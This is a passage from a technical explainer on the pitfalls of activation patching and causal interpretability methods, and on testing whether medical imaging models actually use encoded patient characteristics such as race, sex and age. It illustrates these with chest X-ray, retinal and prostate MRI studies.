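If either head is enough, disrupting A in the clean run changes nothing, because B still supplies the evidence, but restoring A in the corrupted run brings the logit back to 2.0. If the model needs both heads, disrupting A alone causes the full drop in the logit, and restoring A alone has no effect. A team that only disrupts single heads would therefore dismiss two redundant heads as irrelevant, and a team that only restores them would dismiss two heads the model needs.

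Joint patching corrects both mistakes. Disrupting A and B together lowers the logit to −1.0 if they are redundant and leaves it at 2.0 if they are irrelevant. Restoring them together raises it to 2.0 if the model needs both. The last column of the table summarises the four measurements:

$$\text{interaction} = m(AB) - m(A) - m(B) + m(\text{neither})$$

It is zero when the two effects simply add up, negative for redundant heads and positive for heads that depend on each other.

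Testing combinations of heads is difficult because there are so many. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss three heads that can each perform the same function alone, because disrupting any two of them does not change the output.

### The interaction inside an ordinary patching score

Interactions affect even the score of a single head, because the rest of the network acts as the second factor. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work this out using causal mediation analysis. Disrupting a head in the clean run measures what they call its natural indirect effect (NIE). Restoring it in the corrupted run measures its pure indirect effect (PIE). The two differ by an interaction:

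$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}, \qquad \text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{disrupted}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

In the earlier effusion example, restoring the head raised the logit from −1.0 to 1.1, so the PIE is 2.1. Disrupting it lowered the logit from 2.0 to 1.4, so the NIE is 0.6. INT is 2.0 − 1.1 − 1.4 − 1.0 = −1.5. The head's effect is more than three times as large when the rest of the network is processing an X-ray without fluid as when it is processing one with fluid.

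This happens because the replaced output is one term in a sum, and later layers combine the terms nonlinearly, so no fixed share of the model's output can be attributed to the head. If those layers were linear, INT would be zero. INT also shrinks when the two inputs are similar. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads by NIE and PIE had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted sentence only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used different names with none repeated. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with different, unrepeated names was only 0.15.

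In the famous circuit, one of the heads that copy the right name had a PIE of 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, but its INT of −2.281 reduced its NIE to 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Ranking by PIE also misses nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. They score close to zero because restoring them does little when the sentence around them repeats no name.

Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise that preference by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so their contribution has no single value.

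Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT. They do not conclude that researchers should abandon patching, or even try to remove INT. A team that restores and disrupts the same head already has the four numbers needed to calculate it. A value near zero means that the head's effect depends little on which of the two inputs the rest of the network receives. Using X-rays that differ only in the fluid should help keep INT small.

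### The combinations that single patches never reach

If head A feeds head B, patching A also makes B recompute its output from the new input. The experiment therefore doesn't show the effect of combining A's new output with B's old one.

Patching one head at a time can fail to distinguish between two models of the output. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of heads A and B, both 0 in the clean run, and let B normally copy A. Patching A to 1 gives $(a, b) = (1, 1)$, and patching B to 3 gives $(0, 3)$. Two models of the output that differ only by the term $a(b-a)$ agree in both experiments, and in every other experiment that patches only one head, because the term is always zero. They differ by 2 at $(1, 3)$, which requires patching both heads.

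Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, generalise this to any linear connection $b = ma + c$, where the hidden term is

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

and $a_0$ is A's clean output. The problem grows with the number of heads. A cubic formula in two outputs has 10 coefficients, and single patches determine 7 independent combinations of them. With five outputs there are 56 coefficients, and single patches determine only 16 combinations.

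Real connections are not exactly linear, so how well single patches constrain this term in practice has to be measured. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, after excluding runs in which the output hardly varied. Single patches were always at least slightly sensitive to the term, but in 171 runs its mean square was more than ten times larger on the states that joint patching reached than on those that single patches reached. Randomly chosen terms sometimes came close to that ratio, though in 180 runs the predicted term had a higher ratio than 95% of them. These figures show how visible such an interaction would be, but do not establish that the models contain one.

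To measure it directly, they propose a four-point contrast. Let $u$ be a replacement output for A and $v$ one for B, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output (and not for an output of zero):

$$T_C(u,v) = Y(u,v) + Y(0,0) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v)$$

The usual patch of B measures its effect with A unchanged, $Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)$. Once A has changed, B's effect is $Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)$. The contrast is the difference between these two effects, so it is zero when B has the same effect whether or not A has changed.

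The team tried this on GPT-2. A was the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and B was the name-copying heads. The result favours the defenders of patching. Across runs, the typical contrast had a median of 2.62% of B's effect, and the largest contrast had a median of 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met the team's preset size limits. They still call the finding exploratory, because the same contrast for heads with no known role was mostly too small to separate from numerical noise.

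The finding is also limited because the experiment held B's output fixed, so it did not test how A changes what B writes, which is A's main role in the circuit. The finding does not contradict Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found large interactions between one head and the entire rest of the network. It does show that measuring the contrast is more reliable than extrapolating it from single patches. A cubic formula fitted to the single patches predicted the contrast with a median error of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero gave an error of 0.010.

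### Self-repair after ablation

Redundancy can also appear only after components are ablated. In GPT-2, ablating the three main name-copying heads changes the margin between the right and wrong names by just 0.28, from an original 2.57, so someone who ablated only those heads would conclude that they hardly matter. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

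*Copy Suppression* (2023) found two responses behind this recovery. Backup heads attend more to the right name once the main heads are removed, which raises its score. Other heads normally lower the score of whatever name the main heads are promoting, and they do this less when there is nothing to suppress. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual heads on ordinary text and described self-repair as imperfect and noisy.

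Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by measuring every other head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups had responded to the loss of the main heads rather than to disruption in general.

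Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and gradually changed the main signal from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral (0) to that of the opposite answer (−1). The contribution of a later component usually followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

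Suppose own is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −2. The component contributes −1.5 in the intact model, which works against the right answer, and +0.5 once the signal is neutral, which supports it. It looks like a backup that has become active, but its response to the signal was the same all along. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The team had selected components whose weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true", so this proportion may not hold elsewhere. On this account, setting a component to zero, to an average or to its value on another input applies the same intervention at different strengths, which would explain why the results often disagree.

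Both accounts may be right about different heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the backups most similar to the main heads had about the same effect with or without them. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were removed. Either way, if ablating one head in the effusion classifier changes nothing, the next step is to ablate it together with others before calling it unimportant.

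### The subspace illusion

A component usually carries several kinds of information, so researchers often patch a single direction within its activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected output by a route the model does not otherwise use.

Their example is a network with three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so $y = x$. The first unit has no connection to the output, the second is always 0, and the third does the work. Now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the activations for $x = 5$, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

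$$(1, 0, 1) \;\to\; (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is what the network would give for 5, although the patch did not include the third unit. The first unit supplied a difference between the two inputs, and the patch turned that difference into a value of the second unit that never occurs in normal use.

They found something similar in GPT-2, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. Patching along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names, while patching the entire layer changed the difference by 8% in the opposite direction. When they removed the part of the learned direction that cannot affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

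Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same stripping to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is responsible for the output, and only 20% of its effect survived. The test can therefore lead researchers to reject a correct direction. They also note that patches in GPT-2's MLP layers changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of about half the logit difference matters even if the answer doesn't change, because several components may contribute to the answer.

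The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns it into a general check by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole changes the logit by 1.0 and a learned direction changes it by 3.0, the remainder must change it by about −2.0. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input change, most of the excess disappeared.

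A misleading direction can pass this check. The one in the toy network would, because patching all three units also changes the output by 4. A direction that fails the check may still be one the model uses. The direction that Makelov and colleagues present as their success, in the activations that pass between layers, scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching those activations in full, but they had other evidence that the model uses it.

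### Fast estimates that miss important heads

Attribution patching adds another source of error because it replaces the actual patch with a gradient-based estimate. Zhang and Wang report that a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate. The head's reliability score was 1.32, above the 0.3 at which they recommend a correction, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

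The correction works well in some cases and badly in others. On the name task in GPT-2, five correction steps reduced the error for the five most important components from 18.07% to 2.97%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48% because the patch was too large for the approximation. Five steps reduced it only to 18.03%. For factual recall in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the error was still 48.69% after five steps.

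Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a sample of components exactly and add the median error in that sample to attribution patching's estimates for the rest. On single prompts, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% with the same amount of computation as verifying the largest estimates. When they learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts, the error in its estimated average effect on factual completion fell by 75% to 79%.

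Defenders of fast estimates can reasonably answer that they are only for screening, and that any component named in a conclusion needs an exact patch. For a chest X-ray transformer with 144 heads, patching every whole head takes 144 runs per image pair, so a team may not need the estimate unless it also wants to patch each token separately.

### Different images, different circuits

Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of example inputs, and another set can give another circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this problem in image models trained on everyday photographs. They delete images at random, repeat the search many times, and keep only the components that appear in nearly every run. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each image and $\tau$ is the share of runs a component must exceed, then, with high statistical confidence, it stays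 in the circuit after any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or swaps of images. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, that is five. The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. In a circuit for crocodiles, the method kept a component that responds to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds.

That last result should concern a hospital. Stability is a good reason to trust the components that remain, but if the model really does use the birds, or the chest drains, a component that appears in only some searches may be the shortcut the hospital is looking for.

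Different circuits also do not always mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a text-copying task from five language models, using words of different frequency. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches with the same kind of words. Yet each also worked on words of other frequencies, and in the four larger models the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could detect a real difference, since they found two mechanisms in small models trained to follow two separate rules. The level of detail also matters, because keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

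The score used to choose between circuits can also be misleading. It measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when all activations outside the circuit are replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size produced by four search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. Among edited versions of a known circuit for a year-comparison task, the worse circuit had the better score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. The test on new prompts also used activations from other prompts, which favours that choice, but a conclusion that depends so heavily on the replacement should be checked with more than one.

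### The defenders' safeguards

Defenders treat all this as a guide to better experiments. For the effusion classifier, a careful report of a patching result would include:

1. Restoring and disrupting patches for each head, with joint patches for any heads that the team describes as working together or replacing each other.
2. Several corruptions, such as an edited X-ray without fluid, an X-ray from another patient, and average activations.
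3. The same patches on randomly chosen heads of similar depth, and for ablations, sets of heads that do similar damage.
4. A patch of the whole component beside the result for any learned direction within it.
5. Exact patches for every component that a gradient estimate has selected.
6. Results on new patients, and the share of repeated searches in which each component reappears.

Kadu and colleagues add that the team should fix its criteria before seeing the outputs and use the same range of patch strengths in every comparison. When their joint patches covered a narrower range than their single ones, 105 of the 185 runs seemed to contain an interaction that joint patching constrained less well, but only 9 did when the ranges matched.

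A team that had done this could claim that, on 500 new pairs of X-rays differing only in the fluid, restoring the head raised the effusion logit by 2.1 on average and disrupting it lowered the logit by 0.6, and that both effects were much larger than those of the random heads. This claim is compatible with redundancy, self-repair and alternative circuits, because it does not imply that the head is the only route or that the model needs it. To explain the mechanism, the team would still have to trace how later layers use the head's output.

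## Does a model use the patient characteristics it encodes?

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

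The team could not find out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. One ninth of the image was usually almost as informative as the whole, and the networks did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. The way technicians take the images may be part of the explanation. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) lists the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam among the major contributors. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well at other hospitals but race much less well. They appeared to predict race through other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

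If a network can be trained to predict race from an image, the image contains that information. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested whether a diagnostic network also learns it in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same work. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They then replaced its final layer with a new one trained to predict race, keeping the rest of the network frozen. The resulting AUROC for Black patients was 0.86. They had reasoned beforehand that success would suggest the diagnostic network had implicitly learned to recognise race.

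The 2022 paper combines its finding that models can detect race with other teams' reports that chest X-ray models make more mistakes on some racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability", though they acknowledge that their own work established no new disparities. Their concern is reasonable, because a radiologist who can't see race in an X-ray has no way of noticing that a model relies on it. But a model could encode race and do worse on Black patients for another reason, such as less accurate disease labels for those patients.

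### Encoded and given no weight

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined the missing step. They illustrate it with two tasks, sorting objects by colour and by shape, which can relate in three ways:

- *Separate features.* Colour depends on one feature and shape on another, so a network that has learned only the colour feature is no help with shape.
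- *Shared features, different weights.* Both tasks need the same two features but combine them differently. A network trained on colour has everything required for shape, yet shape has no influence on its answers.
- *Correlated answers.* Blue objects are nearly always circles, so anyone who solves one task has largely solved the other, and a model trained on colour may well be using shape.

The middle case is easy to construct for effusion and sex. Let $d$ be 1 if the patient has an effusion and $a$ be 1 if the patient is a woman, and let the embedding consist of two numbers, $x_1 = d + a$ and $x_2 = d - a$.

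| Patient | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Effusion score, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | Sex score, $0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with effusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Man with effusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman without effusion | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Man without effusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both numbers depend on the patient's sex, and a new final layer can predict sex from them perfectly. But the two contributions of $a$ cancel in the effusion score. If the effusion layer instead had the weights 0.6 and 0.4, its score would be $d + 0.2a$, and every woman would score 0.2 higher than a man in the same condition. The new layer would predict sex just as accurately, because its training doesn't involve the effusion layer's weights. Retraining the final layer therefore can't show whether the model uses sex to score effusion.

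Glocker and colleagues call a positive result from a retrained layer necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a patient characteristic. The result is necessary only for showing that the final layer uses it. A network could use a patient's age in an early layer to interpret a shadow, then discard the age information before the embedding.

They repeated the test on CheXpert with four frozen DenseNet-121 encoders. For identifying Black patients, the AUROC of the new layer was as follows:

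| What the encoder had learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, with disease labels | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only, with disease labels | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67 |

The encoder trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it can't have learned to recognise race in one. Its features are general enough that a new layer can learn to predict race from them. Given these results, the 0.86 is only weak evidence that a disease model uses race, although they don't show that it ignores race.

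The team also looked for signs that the disease model uses sex and race. They trained a second network to predict disease, sex and race together, and it detected disease about as well as the disease model, so explicit information about sex and race added little. In the second network's embeddings, patients differed most by sex along the direction of greatest variation, by disease along the next, and by race along the third and fourth. In the disease model's embeddings, sex and race formed no visible pattern along the first four directions, but younger patients clustered with healthy ones.

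That is weak evidence of absence, since a small effect could lie outside those four directions in an embedding of 1,024 numbers. However, the model's effusion scores were distributed differently for Black and White patients. It also detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients on a test set that the team had rebalanced for race, age and disease prevalence. These differences could mean that the model used race, or that the two groups differed in effusion size or label quality. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model used race and warned that their methods could miss weak associations.

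### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents ShorT, a method that trains many versions of a model to encode a patient characteristic to different degrees. It then checks whether fairness changes with the encoding.

They gave an effusion classifier a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, the error on age sends a gradient back into the shared encoder. Multiplying that gradient by a positive number pushes the encoder to represent age more strongly, while a negative number pushes it to make age harder to predict. They trained 125 models, using 25 multipliers with five random starts each. They then froze each encoder and measured how accurately a new linear layer could predict age from its output.

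To measure unfairness, they fitted two logistic curves to each model's decisions, one for how the share of effusions it detects changes with age and one for how its false alarm rate does. The average steepness of the two curves, $s$, is 0 if age makes no difference. The odds change by a factor of $e^{10s}$ per decade, so $s = 0.01$ means a change of about 10.5%.

In the original NIH data, patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than those without. The correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness was −0.224, so models that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair. The team then dropped patients to widen the age gap to 11.2 years, and the correlation strengthened to −0.668. When they dropped patients to close the gap, the correlation was 0.116 and no longer statistically significant. The method's result therefore changed with the strength of the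 shortcut, which the team controlled.

The best evidence that encoding is a poor guide to use comes from models that encoded age equally well. A linear layer could predict age from each of them to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, so probing alone would not have distinguished them. Yet the average $s$ was 0.0016 for those trained on the balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on the biased data. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the balanced group and 47% in the biased group.

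ShorT also found a correlation of 0.469 between race encoding and unfairness in classifiers of an enlarged heart on CheXpert. This doesn't contradict Glocker and colleagues, who studied other X-ray findings with another network. A skin model was clearly less accurate for acne in older patients and encoded age strongly, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness. The gap in accuracy presumably had another cause, such as acne looking different in older skin.

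The weakness of ShorT is that it compares 125 different networks instead of examining one. Reversing the gradient for age can change whatever else an encoder learns, and in the effusion models it also lowered accuracy. Brown and colleagues say the test shows whether shortcut learning is present in a training setup, but a hospital with one finished model would still not know what that model uses.

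### Removing 24 characteristics from frozen embeddings

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared encoding with the cost of removal on a much larger scale. They used 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR, six frozen encoders, and 24 characteristics: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. For each characteristic and each of ten X-ray findings, they did the following:

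1. Train a logistic regression on the embeddings to detect the finding, and measure its AUROC.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts every number in the embedding from the characteristic, and subtract the prediction. This is a form of linear erasure.
3. Train a new logistic regression on what remains, and measure its AUROC.
4. Record the drop as the cost of removing the characteristic.

The table shows averages over the encoders and findings.

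| Characteristic | AUROC of a linear probe | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Age | (predicts 55.5% of the variance) | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |

The probe predicted sex most accurately, but removing that information barely reduced the model's performance. Removing information about heart failure reduced performance the most, even though the probe predicted it less accurately. Ranking the characteristics by probe accuracy would therefore have given a badly wrong order for how much the model uses each one.

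The strength of the association between the characteristic and the finding predicted the cost much better. Kim and colleagues measured this association by the odds ratio. If 60% of patients with heart failure have an effusion, compared with 30% of those without heart failure, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, and their ratio is 3.5. The absolute value of the logarithm of this ratio explained 50.6% of the variance in cost across all 1,440 combinations of characteristic, finding and encoder. In the fitted line, going from an odds ratio of 1 (no association) to 3.5 adds about 0.036 to the cost. When tested on findings left out of the fit, the line beat a constant guess for only six of the ten, so the exact numbers don't generalize well to other findings.

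This explanation doesn't fully account for the result for race. Race and age had similar average associations with the findings (0.237 and 0.226 on the logarithmic scale), yet removing age reduced performance eight times as much as removing race. Kim and colleagues suggest that the association for race is concentrated in a few findings and mostly due to other illnesses. If so, the new classifier could recover the same information from the signs of those illnesses.

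#### What the cost measures

Step 3 trains a new classifier, so the drop in performance shows how much worse that classifier does without the information when it can still use the rest of the embedding. That depends heavily on the patients and the labels, and only partly on the encoder. The ranking of the 24 characteristics was nearly the same in all six encoders, with correlations between 0.969 and 0.995. One of the six, a ResNet-50 trained to classify everyday photographs, has no output for effusion, so only the logistic regression trained on its embeddings can be using heart failure to detect effusion.

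A retrained classifier can also hide the model's use of a characteristic by relying on correlated information once that characteristic is removed, as with the gender gap in the biographies. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered performance by 0.026, about 44% less than the sum of the drops from removing each separately, so the three overlap considerably.

Heart failure causes fluid to build up, so the direction that separates patients with it from patients without it is partly a direction for fluid. Removing that direction removes some of the finding itself, as in the earlier example with drains, so the resulting drop in performance may have little to do with heart failure as a separate fact about the patient. For this reason, Kim and colleagues call their measure associational and don't claim that the model relies on the characteristic itself.

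They also limit their claims to *linear* use. After the removal, a small neural network still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a hospital that puts a nonlinear classifier on the embedding could still be using both. When they applied a nonlinear form of erasure to five characteristics, the order did not change, and sex and race were still far below heart failure.

#### Use that AUROC does not register

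Removing a characteristic that the model uses can leave AUROC almost unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the two-number example, the score $d + 0.2a$ ranks every patient with an effusion above every patient without one, so its AUROC is 1 with or without $a$, even though sex raises every woman's score by 0.2. If the hospital's threshold were 0.1, all the women without an effusion would be false positives and none of the men would be.

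Differences of this type are common. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers on frozen embeddings and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No classifier had a significant difference in AUROC at either hospital. With the same threshold for everyone, however, 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other had significantly different false positive rates. The median differences were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. An encoder with random weights produced the same pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that encoders learn to use race. The groups may differ in other ways that shift the scores.

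Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by recalculating the effect of removing each characteristic with a measure based on yes-or-no decisions, and the effects for sex and race stayed near zero. But that measure still averages over all patients. It would be more informative to keep the original classifier in place and measure how removal changes each group's false positive rate.

### Shortcuts and diseases that resemble ageing

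A large drop in performance is ambiguous as well. Glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the appearance of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If removing age from a model's embeddings makes it worse at detecting glaucoma, the model may have been classifying older-looking eyes as diseased, a shortcut that would harm healthy older patients. Alternatively, the signs of glaucoma may lie partly along the same direction as the signs of age, so that removing age also removed legitimate evidence of the disease.

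Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposes a way to tell these apart. A shortcut helps only if age predicts the disease among the patients in question, while shared signs should help even if it doesn't. The test therefore removes the association by choosing the patients:

1. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years.
2. Train a classifier on these pairs, remove the directions for age and sex, train another, and record the change in AUROC, $\Delta_M$. A negative value is a loss.
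3. Give every patient the age and sex of another patient at random, calculate directions from these false labels, remove those instead, and record the change. Repeat this 20 times.
4. Subtract the average change in step 3 from the change in step 2:

$$E = \Delta_M - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\Delta_M^{(k)}$$

5. Repeat everything with 20 different pairings and average the results.

Step 3 needs the shuffled control because removing any two directions can lower performance. In an early layer of one model, removing the age and sex directions from matched X-rays lowered performance by 0.023, but removing shuffled directions lowered it by 0.024, so the first drop is not clear evidence of shared biology.

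Sharma applied the test to glaucoma in two collections of retinal photographs, PAPILA and ODIR-5K, and to an enlarged heart and effusion in the NIH X-rays. Removing age and sex from the full data reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and disease, six of which are shown in the table. RETFound and Dual-IFM are foundation models for retinal images.

| Disease and model | Change in AUROC, all patients | $E$, matched on age | $E$, matched on age and sex |
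|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma (PAPILA), RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 | not tested |
| Glaucoma (PAPILA), DINOv2 | −0.090 | +0.003 | not tested |
| Glaucoma (PAPILA), Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.010 | not tested |
| Glaucoma (ODIR-5K), RETFound | −0.022 | −0.008 | −0.0003 |
| Enlarged heart, DINOv2-L | −0.023 | −0.008 | −0.0002 |
| Effusion, RAD-DINO | −0.013 | +0.0003 | +0.0004 |

Matching on age alone left small losses in some cases, which an auditor might have attributed to biology. Matching on sex as well removed these losses. Sharma concludes that every loss is best explained by a shortcut.

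How strongly a model encoded a patient characteristic was again a poor predictor of how much the model used it. On PAPILA, a linear probe explained 65% of the variance in age with RETFound and only 34% with DINOv2, yet removing age information reduced DINOv2's performance more.

#### Checking the test on planted answers

A test that never finds shared biology might be unable to detect it, so Sharma built cases with known answers from the ODIR-5K embeddings. Choosing younger healthy patients added a shortcut by widening the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's cost on all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but $E$ after age matching hardly changed, from −0.006 to −0.005, which is the correct result for an added shortcut.

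Next, Sharma planted a shared sign by shifting the embeddings of all diseased eyes along the age direction, so that they looked older regardless of the patient's age. A shift of half a standard deviation gave an $E$ of −0.007. The opposite check used a disease label that depended on actual age and on nothing else related to it, so $E$ should have been about zero. It was for RETFound, but for DINOv2 the test falsely indicated shared biology in three of six attempts, with values as low as −0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the smallest effect the test can resolve.

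That number refers to $E$, not to the size of the shared sign. When the planted shift was a quarter of a standard deviation, RETFound's performance drop on all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.081, but $E$ was only −0.004. That is within the test's resolution, so the test would have labelled a real overlap of this size a "shortcut". $E$ stayed small because the retrained classifier rebuilds most of the missing signal from correlated directions. In another version of the check, in which the position along the age direction helped to define the disease, the test found nothing.

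The conclusion about an enlarged heart is more secure. The test used 1,494 matched pairs, and the same quarter-deviation shift in the X-ray embeddings gave an $E$ of −0.010, far from the −0.0002 in the real data.

#### The 79 pairs in PAPILA

PAPILA has the largest performance losses and the smallest sample. Only 79 pairs of eyes remained after matching, too few to match on sex as well, so the dataset never underwent the full test. Sharma measured the test's resolution on ODIR-5K, which has 316 pairs, and the resolution is very unlikely to be as fine on PAPILA, which has a quarter as many.

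The reported uncertainty supports this doubt. In one check on an earlier layer of DINOv2, the 95% interval for the change in the matched comparison ran from a loss of 0.033 to a gain of 0.029. In another analysis, which split the original loss of 0.090 by age band (under 60, 60 to 69, and 70 or over), 0.034 of the loss arose within the bands. This part could reflect biology, but it need not, because age still varies within a band. For RETFound, only 0.006 of the 0.057 loss arose within bands.

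Most of the drop in performance on PAPILA probably depends on its healthy patients being younger than those with glaucoma. At least for DINOv2, the data don't rule out that some of the drop comes from signs that glaucoma and ageing share.

The glaucoma scores alone provide further evidence of a shortcut. Among healthy eyes in PAPILA, the classifier on the frozen RETFound gave older patients higher glaucoma scores, with a correlation of 0.26. After Sharma fine-tuned part of RETFound together with a separate final layer, the correlation rose to between 0.47 and 0.50, although accuracy on the full dataset hardly changed. However, the correlation could also arise because healthy older eyes look more like eyes with glaucoma.

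### Prostate scans and retrained encoders

In *Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how hiding a characteristic affects a network's accuracy. Their network predicts from an MRI scan whether a prostate tumour is above the lowest grade. For each of 12 clinical variables, they retrained the network with a reversed gradient, as in ShorT, so that the encoder would hide that variable. They interpret a gain in accuracy as a sign that the variable had been a harmful shortcut, and a loss as a sign that it carried information about the disease.

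On the hospital's own test patients, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.676. Hiding age raised it by 0.012 and hiding alcohol use by 0.014. Hiding the level of PSA, a protein in the blood that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer, lowered it by 0.019, and hiding the volume of the prostate lowered it by 0.076. On 576 patients from an older study, hiding PSA and prostate volume still lowered the AUROC significantly, by 0.015 and 0.032, but the gain from hiding age was no longer significant.

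The losses in performance are more convincing than the gains. Hiding 10 of the 12 variables raised the average AUROC on the hospital's own patients. One of the 10 was the radiologist's suspicion score, which should be useful. Gradient reversal may slightly improve this kind of network regardless of which variable it hides, by reducing overfitting. Hiding a randomly shuffled variable, as in Sharma's control, would test this. The large loss for prostate volume could also occur because removing information about the organ's size from the encoding removes much other information about the image. The paper presents its results as a sensitivity analysis, not as proof of causes.

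### An experiment on a finished model

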